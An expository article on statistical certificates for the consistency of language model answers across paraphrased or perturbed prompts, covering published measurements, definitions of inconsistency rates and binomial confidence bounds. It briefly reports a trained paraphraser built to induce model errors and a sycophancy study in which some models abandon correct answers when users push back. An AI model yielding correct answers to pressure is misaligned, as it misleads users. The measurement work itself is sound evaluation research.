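# Statistical certificates for the consistency of language model answers across prompt variants

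## Prompt variants, inconsistent answers and the idea of a certificate

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the text that a user gives it. The reply can depend on features of the prompt that should not matter, such as the order of its clauses or an unrelated passage in front of the question. Researchers study this by writing many versions of one prompt and comparing the answers. To produce a statistical certificate of consistency, a tester draws versions of the prompt at random, counts how often the answers disagree, and calculates an upper limit on the rate of disagreement, with a stated confidence that the limit is correct.

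In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League football competition. It correctly answered Liverpool. When they put a long string of made-up words before the same question, it answered Napoli, with Liverpool third.

The original question is the base prompt. A prompt variant is either a paraphrase of the base prompt or the base prompt with inserted text that should not change the answer, like the made-up words. *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) uses paraphrases of opinion questions, such as whether higher education should be free for students. One of the five paraphrases printed for that question asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial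 burden. These are close, but someone could want grants for poorer students and still oppose abolishing fees, so a model that answers the two differently has not necessarily contradicted itself. This difficulty affects every measurement below.

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because its responses are generated partly at random. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over whole responses, and each response is one draw from it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature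 spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. At temperature 0, the software instead always picks the highest-scoring token. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports that the OpenAI and Google interfaces accept temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1.

At temperature 1, GPT-5.4 might sometimes have answered Napoli even with no made-up words in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by asking each question 20 times without inserted text and 20 times with it, then comparing the shares of correct answers.

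### How often answers change

The most detailed recent figures on paraphrases come from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They sampled questions from four standard collections, SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, instructed each time to vary either the structure, such as by reordering clauses, or the tone, such as by sounding polite. The team discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check that the meaning was the same, and a smaller classifier to check that each question implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the collection.

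The 13 models ran from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included Llama and Qwen models of various sizes, so none of them is recent. All of them answered without random sampling, which leaves the wording as the main source of change. The team labelled each answer correct or incorrect, with "not attempted" as a third label for the factual questions. They report several rates:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the label on the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases.
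- The disagreement rate is the share of questions that received at least two different labels.
- The flip rate looks only at questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording, and gives the share for which the majority label across paraphrases is no longer "correct".

For GPT-4.1, the strongest of the general-purpose models on the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues obtained these results, in per cent:

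| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Correct by majority across paraphrases | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Correct in every wording | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Disagreement rate | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| Flip rate | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The SimpleQA column shows that accuracy can stay steady while many answers change. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 38.3% to 38.4%, yet the label changed for about one question in seven. The model lost 11.3% of its correct answers (roughly 4.3% of all questions) and became correct on 7.2% of the other questions (roughly 4.4% of all questions), so the losses and gains nearly cancelled. The remaining label changes were switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. Other models were less consistent. GPT-4o had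 a flip rate of 31.9% on SimpleQA, and the smallest Qwen 3 model had a disagreement rate of 47.6% on GSM8K.

The published disagreement rate of 15.1% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is probably too low. The model was correct on 94.0% of the original questions but on only 70.0% in every wording, so at least 24% of the questions must have drawn both a right and a wrong answer. That does not fit a rate of 15.1% under the paper's own definition of disagreement. Faulty paraphrases, on the other hand, make models look less consistent than they are. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. They conclude that the overall pattern survives, and it clearly does for the weaker models. For the strong models on easy arithmetic, the stricter check removed a third to a half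 of the apparent inconsistency.

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers can measure only the consistency of the answers. Alhetelah and Ahmad put 200 such questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models at temperature 0 and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, they calculated the share of answers that matched the majority answer. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 90%. With five paraphrases per question, that is about one answer that differed from the majority for every two questions.

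A model that says "Yes" to nearly everything will also have a high share, since its answers will match whatever the wording. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for those three models but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, whose raw rates were also high.

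Inserted text has similar effects in newer models. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the made-up words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 0.3. But on the tenth of questions where the words did the most harm, Zhang and colleagues found that the chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 points for GPT-5.5, after correcting for sampling noise. Both models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Even a little reasoning sharply reduced the effect for GPT-5.4 but did not eliminate it.

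Made-up words are unusual in prompts. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) instead inserted ordinary sentences that stay on topic without revealing the answer. For example, before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they inserted a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They tested 16 models on six collections of questions and another ten models on one of those collections. For each question, they drew 30 responses with the inserted sentences and 30 without, then converted the distance between the two sets of responses into a consistency score from 0 to 1.

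Wu and colleagues found that consistent answers are somewhat more likely to be correct. On SimpleQA, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 92% on arithmetic word problems but only 60% on high-school statistics. The statistics set also contained a sizeable cluster of questions that models consistently answered badly, and the inserted sentences made little difference. Wu and colleagues state that a model can be consistent and still wrong. A certificate of consistency has the same limit, so a model that wrongly answered Napoli every time would pass.

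A recent study by Dalla Pria and colleagues looks less worrying. They put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, asking each question 30 times in its original wording and 30 times in each of five reformulations that prescribed a style of reasoning. Average similarity between answers was 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score compares numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, and 0.5 means that two summaries have no similarity in direction. Two long answers on the same topic can also score high while differing on the point that matters. For both reasons, the averages should not be read as 3% to 7% inconsistency. For the reformulations, the researchers also averaged the 30 answers to each version before comparing versions, which removes much of the variation that a single user would see.

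### Why a measured percentage is not yet a guarantee

All these figures describe variants that somebody wrote and tested. A person who relies on a model cares about the variants that nobody has tried yet, and extending the figures to those variants requires an argument.

The source of the variants is part of the difficulty. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to paraphrase factual questions in ways that keep their meaning but still cause errors. They started with questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly from SimpleQuestions, another factual collection. With one paraphrase per question, about 10% of the answers became wrong. With five, at least one paraphrase led to a wrong answer for about 25% of the questions.

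Yu and colleagues also compared generators, the programs that write the variants. On TruthfulQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, one paraphrase from the trained generator caused an error 55% of the time, against 34% for the same generator before training. Some of that gap arises because they counted an error only when the paraphrase kept the question's meaning, and the trained generator's paraphrases did so more often (87% against 65%). Still, the questions and the model under test were the same in both cases. An inconsistency rate therefore has a definite meaning only when the variant distribution, the probability distribution from which the variants are drawn, is specified.

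The result of a consistency test also depends on chance, because the test covers only some of the possible rewordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a test of whether rewording prompts shifted a pattern in models' decisions. The test used one paraphrase per prompt, kept the 262 paraphrases that two separate judge models accepted, and detected no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. This is useful evidence about the average over prompts, but it doesn't show whether a model's decision on any single prompt would change under further rewordings.

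A model that gives the same answer to 20 rewordings of a prompt may still change its answer on others. If 10% of all variants change the answer, the chance that a tester would see no changes in 20 random variants is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

To estimate how far off a measurement can be, statisticians describe each test by a Bernoulli variable $X$, which equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Here $X = 1$ if the answer to a randomly drawn variant disagrees with the answer to the base prompt, and $X = 0$ if it agrees. The unknown $p$ is the inconsistency rate, and it depends on which of several competing definitions of disagreement is chosen. A series of $n$ tests gives $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$.

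The usual calculations require the draws to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Testers can easily violate this by accident. If a tester asks a generator for twenty paraphrases in one reply, it will tend to avoid repeats, so each paraphrase depends on the ones before. If the provider updates the model halfway through the test, the later draws no longer share a distribution with the earlier ones. Variants that pass a filter are still i.i.d. as long as the filter checks each candidate separately, but they come from the distribution of passing variants rather than the original one.

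With i.i.d. draws, a tester can arrive at a statement such as "the inconsistency rate is at most 10%, with 95% confidence". The 10% is a limit on $p$, meaning that at most one in ten of the variants that the distribution would produce changes the answer. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would give a true bound at least 95% of the time if it were repeated with fresh draws. It does not mean that the model is consistent on 95% of variants. Strictly, it is not the probability that this particular bound is true either, because $p$ is fixed and the bound is either right or wrong. An organisation that issued 1,000 such certificates should expect up to 50 false ones on average, and could not tell from the certificates which ones were false.

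### The five steps of a certificate

The football question can serve as the base prompt, with GPT-5.4 as the target model, the model whose consistency the tester wants to certify.

1. **Draw variants.** The tester fixes a variant distribution, for instance 100 made-up words picked at random from a set list and placed before the question, and draws $n$ variants from it. In the simplest kind of certificate the tester also fixes $n$ in advance.
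2. **Query the model.** Each variant goes to GPT-5.4 in a fresh session, with the same temperature and other settings throughout. In a continuing conversation, earlier answers could influence later ones. If the temperature is above 0, the rate will include disagreement due to random sampling as well as disagreement due to the inserted words.
3. **Judge the answers.** A rule, a classifier or another language model compares each answer with the reference answer, which the tester obtained from the base prompt beforehand. Even here a crude judge can fail. A rule that searched for the word "Liverpool" would pass the wrong answer from the opening example, because that answer mentions Liverpool in third place.
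4. **Count.** The tester adds up the disagreements, which gives a number $k$ out of $n$.
5. **Compute the bound.** A formula converts $k$, $n$ and the chosen confidence level into an upper bound on the inconsistency rate.

For the last step, suppose the tester tries 29 variants and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 10% or more, the probability of finding none would be at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. The tester can therefore state an upper bound of 10% with 95% confidence. Any disagreement among the 29 would give a higher bound. Under this bound, up to one variant in ten could still produce Napoli, whereas a worst-case proof would have to rule out every such variant in a defined set. The bound also applies only to this question, this way of inserting words, this judge, and GPT-5.4 with these settings, and the certificate should state all of these next to the two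 percentages.

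## What is certified: the inconsistency rate and its definitions

In the football example, the tester stored one answer, Liverpool, and counted the variants that produced a different answer. This is one definition of the inconsistency rate. Researchers use at least three others, and the same model with the same variants can score 10% on one of them and 41% on another.

Let $V$ be a variant drawn at random from the variant distribution $D$, and let $M(V)$ be the target model's answer to it. The judge is a function $J$ that equals 1 if two answers disagree and 0 if they agree. The inconsistency rate is then

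$$p = \Pr_{V \sim D}\big[J(M(V), a) = 1\big],$$

where $a$ is the answer that the tester compares with. The probability covers the random choice of the variant and also, at temperatures above 0, the random choice of tokens. The definitions differ in where $a$ comes from and in how many answers go into one test.

### Four definitions

1. The tester fixes an answer to the base prompt and compares every variant's answer with it.
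2. The tester draws two independent variants and compares their answers with each other. The answer to the base prompt plays no part.
3. The tester draws a set of $k$ variants and records a failure if any two of the $k$ answers disagree.
4. The tester takes two prompts that should get the same answer, such as a medical question about a man and the same question about a woman, and puts one random insertion into both. A failure is an insertion for which the two answers disagree. LLMCert-B, a certifier for bias, uses paired prompts.

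Suppose that 90% of variants yield answer A, 10% yield answer B, and the model always answers a given variant in the same way. The four rates are:

| Definition | Rate | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the base answer, if that is A | 10% | $0.1$ |
| Disagreement between two variants | 18% | $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$ |
| Any disagreement among five variants | 41% | $1 - 0.9^5 - 0.1^5$ |
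| Disagreement between paired prompts | 0% to 20% | depends on the overlap |

For the last row, suppose that each of the two prompts yields B for 10% of the insertions. If the same insertions produce B for both prompts, the two answers always agree and the rate is 0%. If no insertion produces B for both, the rate is 20%. A model can therefore react strongly to inserted text and still have a rate of 0% on paired prompts. This rate suits a test for bias, where the tester cares whether the man and the woman get the same answer, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether insertions change the answer.

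A bound under the first definition carries over to the second and third. Two variants that both match the base answer also match each other, so $k$ independent variants all agree with probability at least $(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is at most 10%, two variants disagree at most 19% of the time, and five variants contain a disagreement at most 41% of the time. (This assumes that the judge is itself consistent. With long answers, a judge might match the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.)

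The rate under the first definition can be high even when two random variants seldom disagree. If the base prompt is one of the few wordings that yield B, that rate is 90%, but two random variants still disagree only 18% of the time. A tester who compares variants only with each other cannot tell that the base prompt gives an unusual answer.

Across many questions, the share with at least one error grows more slowly with $k$ than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues found that this share rose from about 10% with one paraphrase per question to about 25% with five. It would have reached 41% if every question had been equally prone to error and the paraphrases independent. The errors probably cluster on some questions.

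The definitions also differ in how many answers each test needs. A hundred answers to variants give 100 tests under the first definition, 50 under the second and 20 under the third with $k = 5$. Pairs that share an answer are not independent, so applying the usual formulas to all 4,950 possible pairs of the hundred answers would give a bound tighter than the data justify.

Finally, the tester has to decide which part of a reply counts as the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that other software can read. With one paraphrase of the instructions, Qwen2.5 7B chose the same category as before 94% of the time, but the share of its replies that contained usable JSON fell from 99% to 31%. The inconsistency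 rate would be near 6% if only the category counted, and above two thirds if the reply also had to contain usable JSON.

### A property of several runs together

Consistency is a relational property, so a tester has to compare answers from several runs to assess it, whereas a single answer is enough to check correctness. For example, the wrong answer "Napoli" can be called inconsistent only in relation to another answer. In a related technique called metamorphic testing, software engineers specify how a program's outputs should relate when they transform its input in a known way.

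Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite that technique as a precedent for their own experiment. They gave models puzzles about people standing in a line, along with versions in which the clues were shuffled and reworded, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini solved 70% of the original puzzles and 72% of the reworded ones. Given only those two rates, the share of puzzles it solved in exactly one version could be anything from 2% to 58%. The actual share was 33%. Accuracy barely changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

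### Separating wording from random decoding

A disagreement rate measured on reworded prompts mixes the effect of wording with that of random decoding. Dalla Pria and colleagues distinguish repeatability, the similarity of answers to one prompt asked many times, from reproducibility, the similarity of answers across rewordings.

An example from Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, shows how large each effect can be. They asked Llama 3 8B, an older model from Meta, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" The probability of a "Yes" was about 0.870, compared with about 0.948 for a second version with dots in "R.A.", each estimated from 168,700 responses. However, the paper gives two wordings of the second prompt. In the main text only the dots are new, but in the caption that reports these numbers the prompt ends with "Was he a great man?", so the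 two prompts may differ in more than punctuation.

The arithmetic is the same in either case. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two "Yes" probabilities. One answer to each prompt will disagree with probability

$$y_1(1-y_2) + y_2(1-y_1) = 0.870 \times 0.052 + 0.948 \times 0.130 \approx 0.168.$$

Two answers to the first prompt disagree with probability $2y_1(1-y_1) \approx 0.226$, and two answers to the second with probability $2y_2(1-y_2) \approx 0.099$. The average of these is

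$$y_1(1-y_1) + y_2(1-y_2) \approx 0.162.$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $y_1^2 - 2y_1y_2 + y_2^2 = (y_1 - y_2)^2$, which here is $0.078^2 \approx 0.006$. So a user who rewords the question sees a disagreement 16.8% of the time, compared with 16.2% on average for a user who repeats the same wording. Random decoding therefore accounts for over 96% of the disagreement.

A fair baseline averages over both prompts. A tester who repeated only the first prompt would get a baseline of 22.6% and conclude that rewording makes the model more consistent.

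The reference answer matters even more. Suppose the tester asks the first prompt once, stores the reply and compares answers to the second prompt with it. The inconsistency rate is 5.2% if the stored reply is "Yes" and 94.8% if it is "No", which happens 13% of the time. Both rates are correct for the same model and prompts. A tester who uses the first definition at a temperature above 0 should either take the most common of many answers as the reference or draw a new reference for every test, which doubles the number of queries.

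The same split works for a whole variant distribution. If $y_V$ is the probability of "Yes" for a randomly drawn variant $V$, then two independent variants disagree with probability

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[y_V(1-y_V)] + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_V).$$

The first term is the disagreement between repeated answers to the same variant. The second is the part due to wording, and it is zero only if every variant has the same "Yes" probability.

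An earlier measure, paraphrastic consistency, has nearly the same form. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) defined it in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. This equals $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$, where $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right and the expectation is over problems. To estimate it, they collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems. A model with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it solves 80% of the problems in every wording and the rest in none, and 0.68, the lowest possible score at that accuracy, if it solves every problem in 80% of its wordings.

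Srikanth and colleagues interpret $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$ as the variance due to paraphrasing. This is correct for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a model that samples its answers, the expression includes both terms of the formula above, so this interpretation attributes some of the randomness in decoding to paraphrasing.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the variation in a model's answers into a part between paraphrases and a part within them. Estimating these parts from few samples introduces another bias. They point out that even a model that ignores wording will appear sensitive to it, because the average of a few random answers varies by chance. For such a model, with $n$ answers per paraphrase, about $1/n$ of the variation will seem to come from wording, which is half of it when $n = 2$. Counting disagreements between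 pairs of answers, separately for pairs from the same prompt and pairs from different prompts, avoids this bias because each count gives an unbiased estimate of its own rate.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, which is sensible for some purposes, but it changes the quantity being measured. Both Fisher prompts favour "Yes", so at temperature 0 the model would answer "Yes" to both and the disagreement would vanish. Two prompts with "Yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 would produce different answers every time at temperature 0, although a tester who sampled their answers would need thousands of responses to tell them apart. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measures how inconsistent a model's reported belief in a statement is with its reported belief in the opposite statement. For one Llama model, the average inconsistency was 0.168 after repeated answers were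 pooled, 0.184 for single random answers, and 0.200 at temperature 0. Most of this inconsistency remains after averaging, unlike in the Fisher example, and temperature 0 makes it look larger.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), rerunning the same model on the same prompts reversed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether it had refused, because how requests are grouped on the hardware affects rounding.

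### A test that tolerates harmless differences

With 168,700 responses per prompt, a standard test of whether $y_1 = y_2$ rejects equality with near certainty. Any two prompts probably differ a little, and with enough data a test of exact equality will detect the difference, even though few users would care about it. Acharyya and colleagues therefore replace the single null hypothesis with a composite one, which allows a set of values.

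The user first lists prompts that count as equivalent. For the Fisher question, the list had 72 entries. They varied the title ("Prof.", "Professor" or none), the form of the name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". Each entry has its own "Yes" probability, and together these probabilities form the null set. The null hypothesis is that the "Yes" probability $y'$ of a new prompt lies within the range of that set. To test it, the user draws $m$ prompts from the list, collects $r$ responses to each of them and to the new prompt, and computes

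$$T = \min_{j}\,\lvert \hat{y}_j - \hat{y}' \rvert,$$

the distance from the new prompt's estimated probability to the nearest estimate from the list. If $T$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the user rejects the hypothesis. A small pilot sample gives a rough range for the null set, from which the procedure chooses $m$, $r$ and $\epsilon$ within a fixed budget.

In the experiment, the new prompt with dots in "R.A." now rarely led to a rejection. Replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist" usually did, and "geneticist" did when the budget was large enough. The experiment took about 24 million responses, 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 and roughly $200. It was cheap because the model is small and answers in one word, and would be expensive with a frontier model that reasons first.

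The test is asymptotically valid, meaning that its false rejection rate is guaranteed to be at or below the chosen level only in the limit, as $m$ and $r$ grow without bound and $r$ grows faster than $m^2$. The proof also assumes that the "Yes" probabilities on the list are spread evenly over an interval, but the paper's own histogram shows that they are not. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the false rejection rate for finite samples, but the limit is loose. For one published run, with 26 prompts and 192,307 responses each, it includes the term $2m/\sqrt{r}$, which alone is about 12%, above the 10% level that the paper uses. The step-by-step version of the procedure uses the much smaller $2m/r$ instead, which seems to be why the run counted as valid. A Clopper-Pearson bound, by contrast, holds at every sample size.

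The list of equivalent prompts plays the same role as the variant distribution in a certificate, and the user is responsible for both. If a model's answers vary greatly across the list, the null set is wide, and almost any new prompt will pass. The test can show that a new prompt lies outside the model's usual spread, but evidence of consistency requires a certificate, which bounds that spread.

### Controls in recent experiments

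The Fisher calculation suggests a simple rule: whatever the tester does with reworded prompts, do the same with repeated ones. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, did this for multiple-choice questions. Changing the order of the options, like paraphrasing, should leave the answer alone. They put 535 questions to three OpenAI models in four different orders, and used the first order a second time as a control. The table gives the share of questions, in per cent, on which the chosen option changed:

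| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change across four orders | 3.6 | 11.6 | 34.2 |
| Two calls, different orders | 1.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 |
| Two calls, same order | 1.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |

The effect of order is best judged by comparing the lower two rows. The top row is about double the bottom row, but it comes from four answers per question instead of two, so it would be higher even if order had no effect. The difference between the lower two rows is statistically reliable only for GPT-6 Luna, at about four points. Even those four points don't isolate the effect of order, because the control repeated only one of the four orders. Repeating only one Fisher prompt gives a misleading baseline for the same reason.

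Agreement rates based on different numbers of answers are not directly comparable, because three answers have more chances to differ than two. Maiti and Chowdhury ran their base prompt three times as a control, and all three runs of Llama 3 8B gave the same category for 87.8% of the news items. The model's agreement between the base prompt and one of the paraphrases was 93.9%. The higher figure does not establish that the model is steadier under rewording than under repetition, since it compares only two answers per item.

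Some controls have to keep more than the prompt constant. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied whether models change an answer when a user objects to it. Their method, SycoLens, replays a conversation that contains a question, the model's earlier answer, one line of pushback such as "Are you sure?", and a request for a final answer. The control conversation is identical except that it omits the pushback. They measure the effect of the pushback as the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven models.

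The controls differed widely between models. On the hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any pushback, while Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so at most 1.1% of the time. If these three had answered the same problems afresh, their answers would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time. Seeing its earlier answer evidently makes a model more likely to keep it. A tester who used fresh repeats as the baseline would have subtracted far too much and might have missed the effect of pushback.

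Paired prompts need a control beyond repetition. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They recommend using paraphrases that alter about as many words as the change under test. With this control, only 5 of 120 comparisons from an earlier study of medical prompts remained significant, though the method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. A certificate for paired prompts needs the same control, because a bound of 15% on disagreement between the male and female versions may describe the model's reaction to any edit.

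Subtracting a control makes certification harder. The disagreement rate is the probability of a single event, so the formulas for Bernoulli variables apply to it, but the difference between two rates is not a probability and can be negative. A tester can certify the raw rate and report the control next to it. To certify the excess, the tester needs an upper bound on one rate and a lower bound on the other, with the permitted chance of error divided between them.

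### Consistent answers that are wrong or useless

A model that refuses every request has an inconsistency rate of zero under all four definitions, if the judge treats two refusals as agreeing. The model that always answers Napoli also has a rate of zero, and it would get a perfect score for paraphrastic consistency. Milder cases occur in real measurements. On the puzzles by Jiang and Zhai, the small model Qwen3.5 9B was consistent on 57% of the pairs that it answered properly, with both answers right on 33% and both wrong on 24%. After correction for its tendency to prefer one of the two possible answers, its agreement was no better than chance.

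The problem gets worse when developers try to raise consistency directly. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. Across many open models, this reduced the number of questions whose answer depended on the order by about a third. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions that the models got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added consistency came from consistently wrong answers.

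Changing an answer can also improve it. When users objected to answers on arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under one mild objection, it gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when a user stated the opposite view with some confidence, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A rate that counts every change as a failure does not distinguish between these two patterns.

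Where the correct answer is known, the tester can require both answers to be correct for a test to pass. The outcome is still yes or no, so the same bounds apply, but this standard can be much stricter. On the longest puzzles, with 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 solved 77.5% in the original wording but only 56.8% in both wordings. Opinion questions and open-ended requests have no answer key, but the tester can at least count refusals of harmless prompts as failures, so that a model cannot get a certificate by declining to answer.

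## Bounds from a fixed number of sampled variants

The 10% bound from 29 consistent variants in the football example is one case of a general formula. At a true inconsistency rate of $p$, $n$ independent variants all agree with the reference answer with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester chooses a small permitted chance of error $\delta$, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and excludes every rate at which a perfect result would have a probability below $\delta$. The highest rate that remains, $u$, satisfies $(1-u)^n = \delta$, which gives the upper bound

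$$u = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

With 58 consistent variants and $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is 5.03%, and the 59th brings it down to 4.95%. The table gives the smallest number of variants, all of them consistent, that supports a given bound:

| Upper bound on the rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the bound is close to $3/n$, because $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$. A bound ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many queries, so extremely small rates require other methods. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes just over 50% more queries for the same bound.

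However, the smallest possible test can easily fail a model whose true disagreement rate is well below the bound. A model with a true rate of 1% should qualify for a 5% certificate, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 variants without a disagreement. A tester who plans for 200 variants can allow up to four disagreements and still certify 5%, and the same model then passes 95% of the time. A more general formula gives the number of disagreements a test can allow.

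### The Clopper-Pearson bound

If $n$ i.i.d. variants each disagree with probability $p$, the number of disagreements $K$ follows a binomial distribution. The tester observes a particular count $k$ and asks of each candidate rate whether so low a count would be too surprising. A candidate fails if it gives $k$ or fewer disagreements a probability below $\delta$. The upper bound is the highest candidate that does not fail, and it solves

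$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which is obtained by inverting a binomial test. When $k = 0$, only the first term remains and the equation becomes $(1-u)^n = \delta$. Other counts have no simple formula, but the sum falls steadily as $u$ rises, so a computer can solve for $u$ by bisection. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) also gives $u$ as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which most statistical software can compute directly.

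Suppose that 2 of 200 variants disagree. If the true rate were 3.0%, a tester would see two or fewer disagreements 5.9% of the time, so the tester cannot exclude that rate at 95% confidence. At 3.2% the probability is 4.4%, so the tester can exclude it. The probability is 5% at a rate of about 3.1%, which is the upper bound. Software often returns a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit. For a tester who wants only an upper bound, the interval's upper limit of 3.6% is half a percentage point higher than necessary.

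The bound is valid because, for any true rate $p$, it is false with probability below $\delta$. It is false only if the count is so low that the test rejects $p$. Let $k^*$ be the highest such count. By the definition of the test, the probability of a count of $k^*$ or lower is below $\delta$.

The probability that the bound is false is often well below $\delta$, because counts are whole numbers. With 200 variants and a true rate of 5%, a nominal 95% bound is false if the tester sees four or fewer disagreements, which happens 2.6% of the time. It cannot also be false at five, because five or fewer disagreements happen 6.2% of the time, which is over the 5% limit. The bound is therefore true 97.4% of the time. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) plots this effect for tests of 20 draws, where upper bounds with a nominal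 confidence of 97.5% were commonly true more than 98.5% of the time. The excess shrinks as the sample grows.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without any binomial sums. If $\hat{p} = k/n$ is the observed rate, then for any $t > 0$

$$\Pr(p - \hat{p} \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the upper bound

$$u = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

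The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any $\lambda > 0$, $p - \hat{p} \ge t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum (p - X_i)} \ge e^{\lambda n t}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold) bounds the probability of this event by $e^{-\lambda n t}$ times the mean of the exponential. Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of one factor per draw. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ when $X_i$ lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most $e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$.

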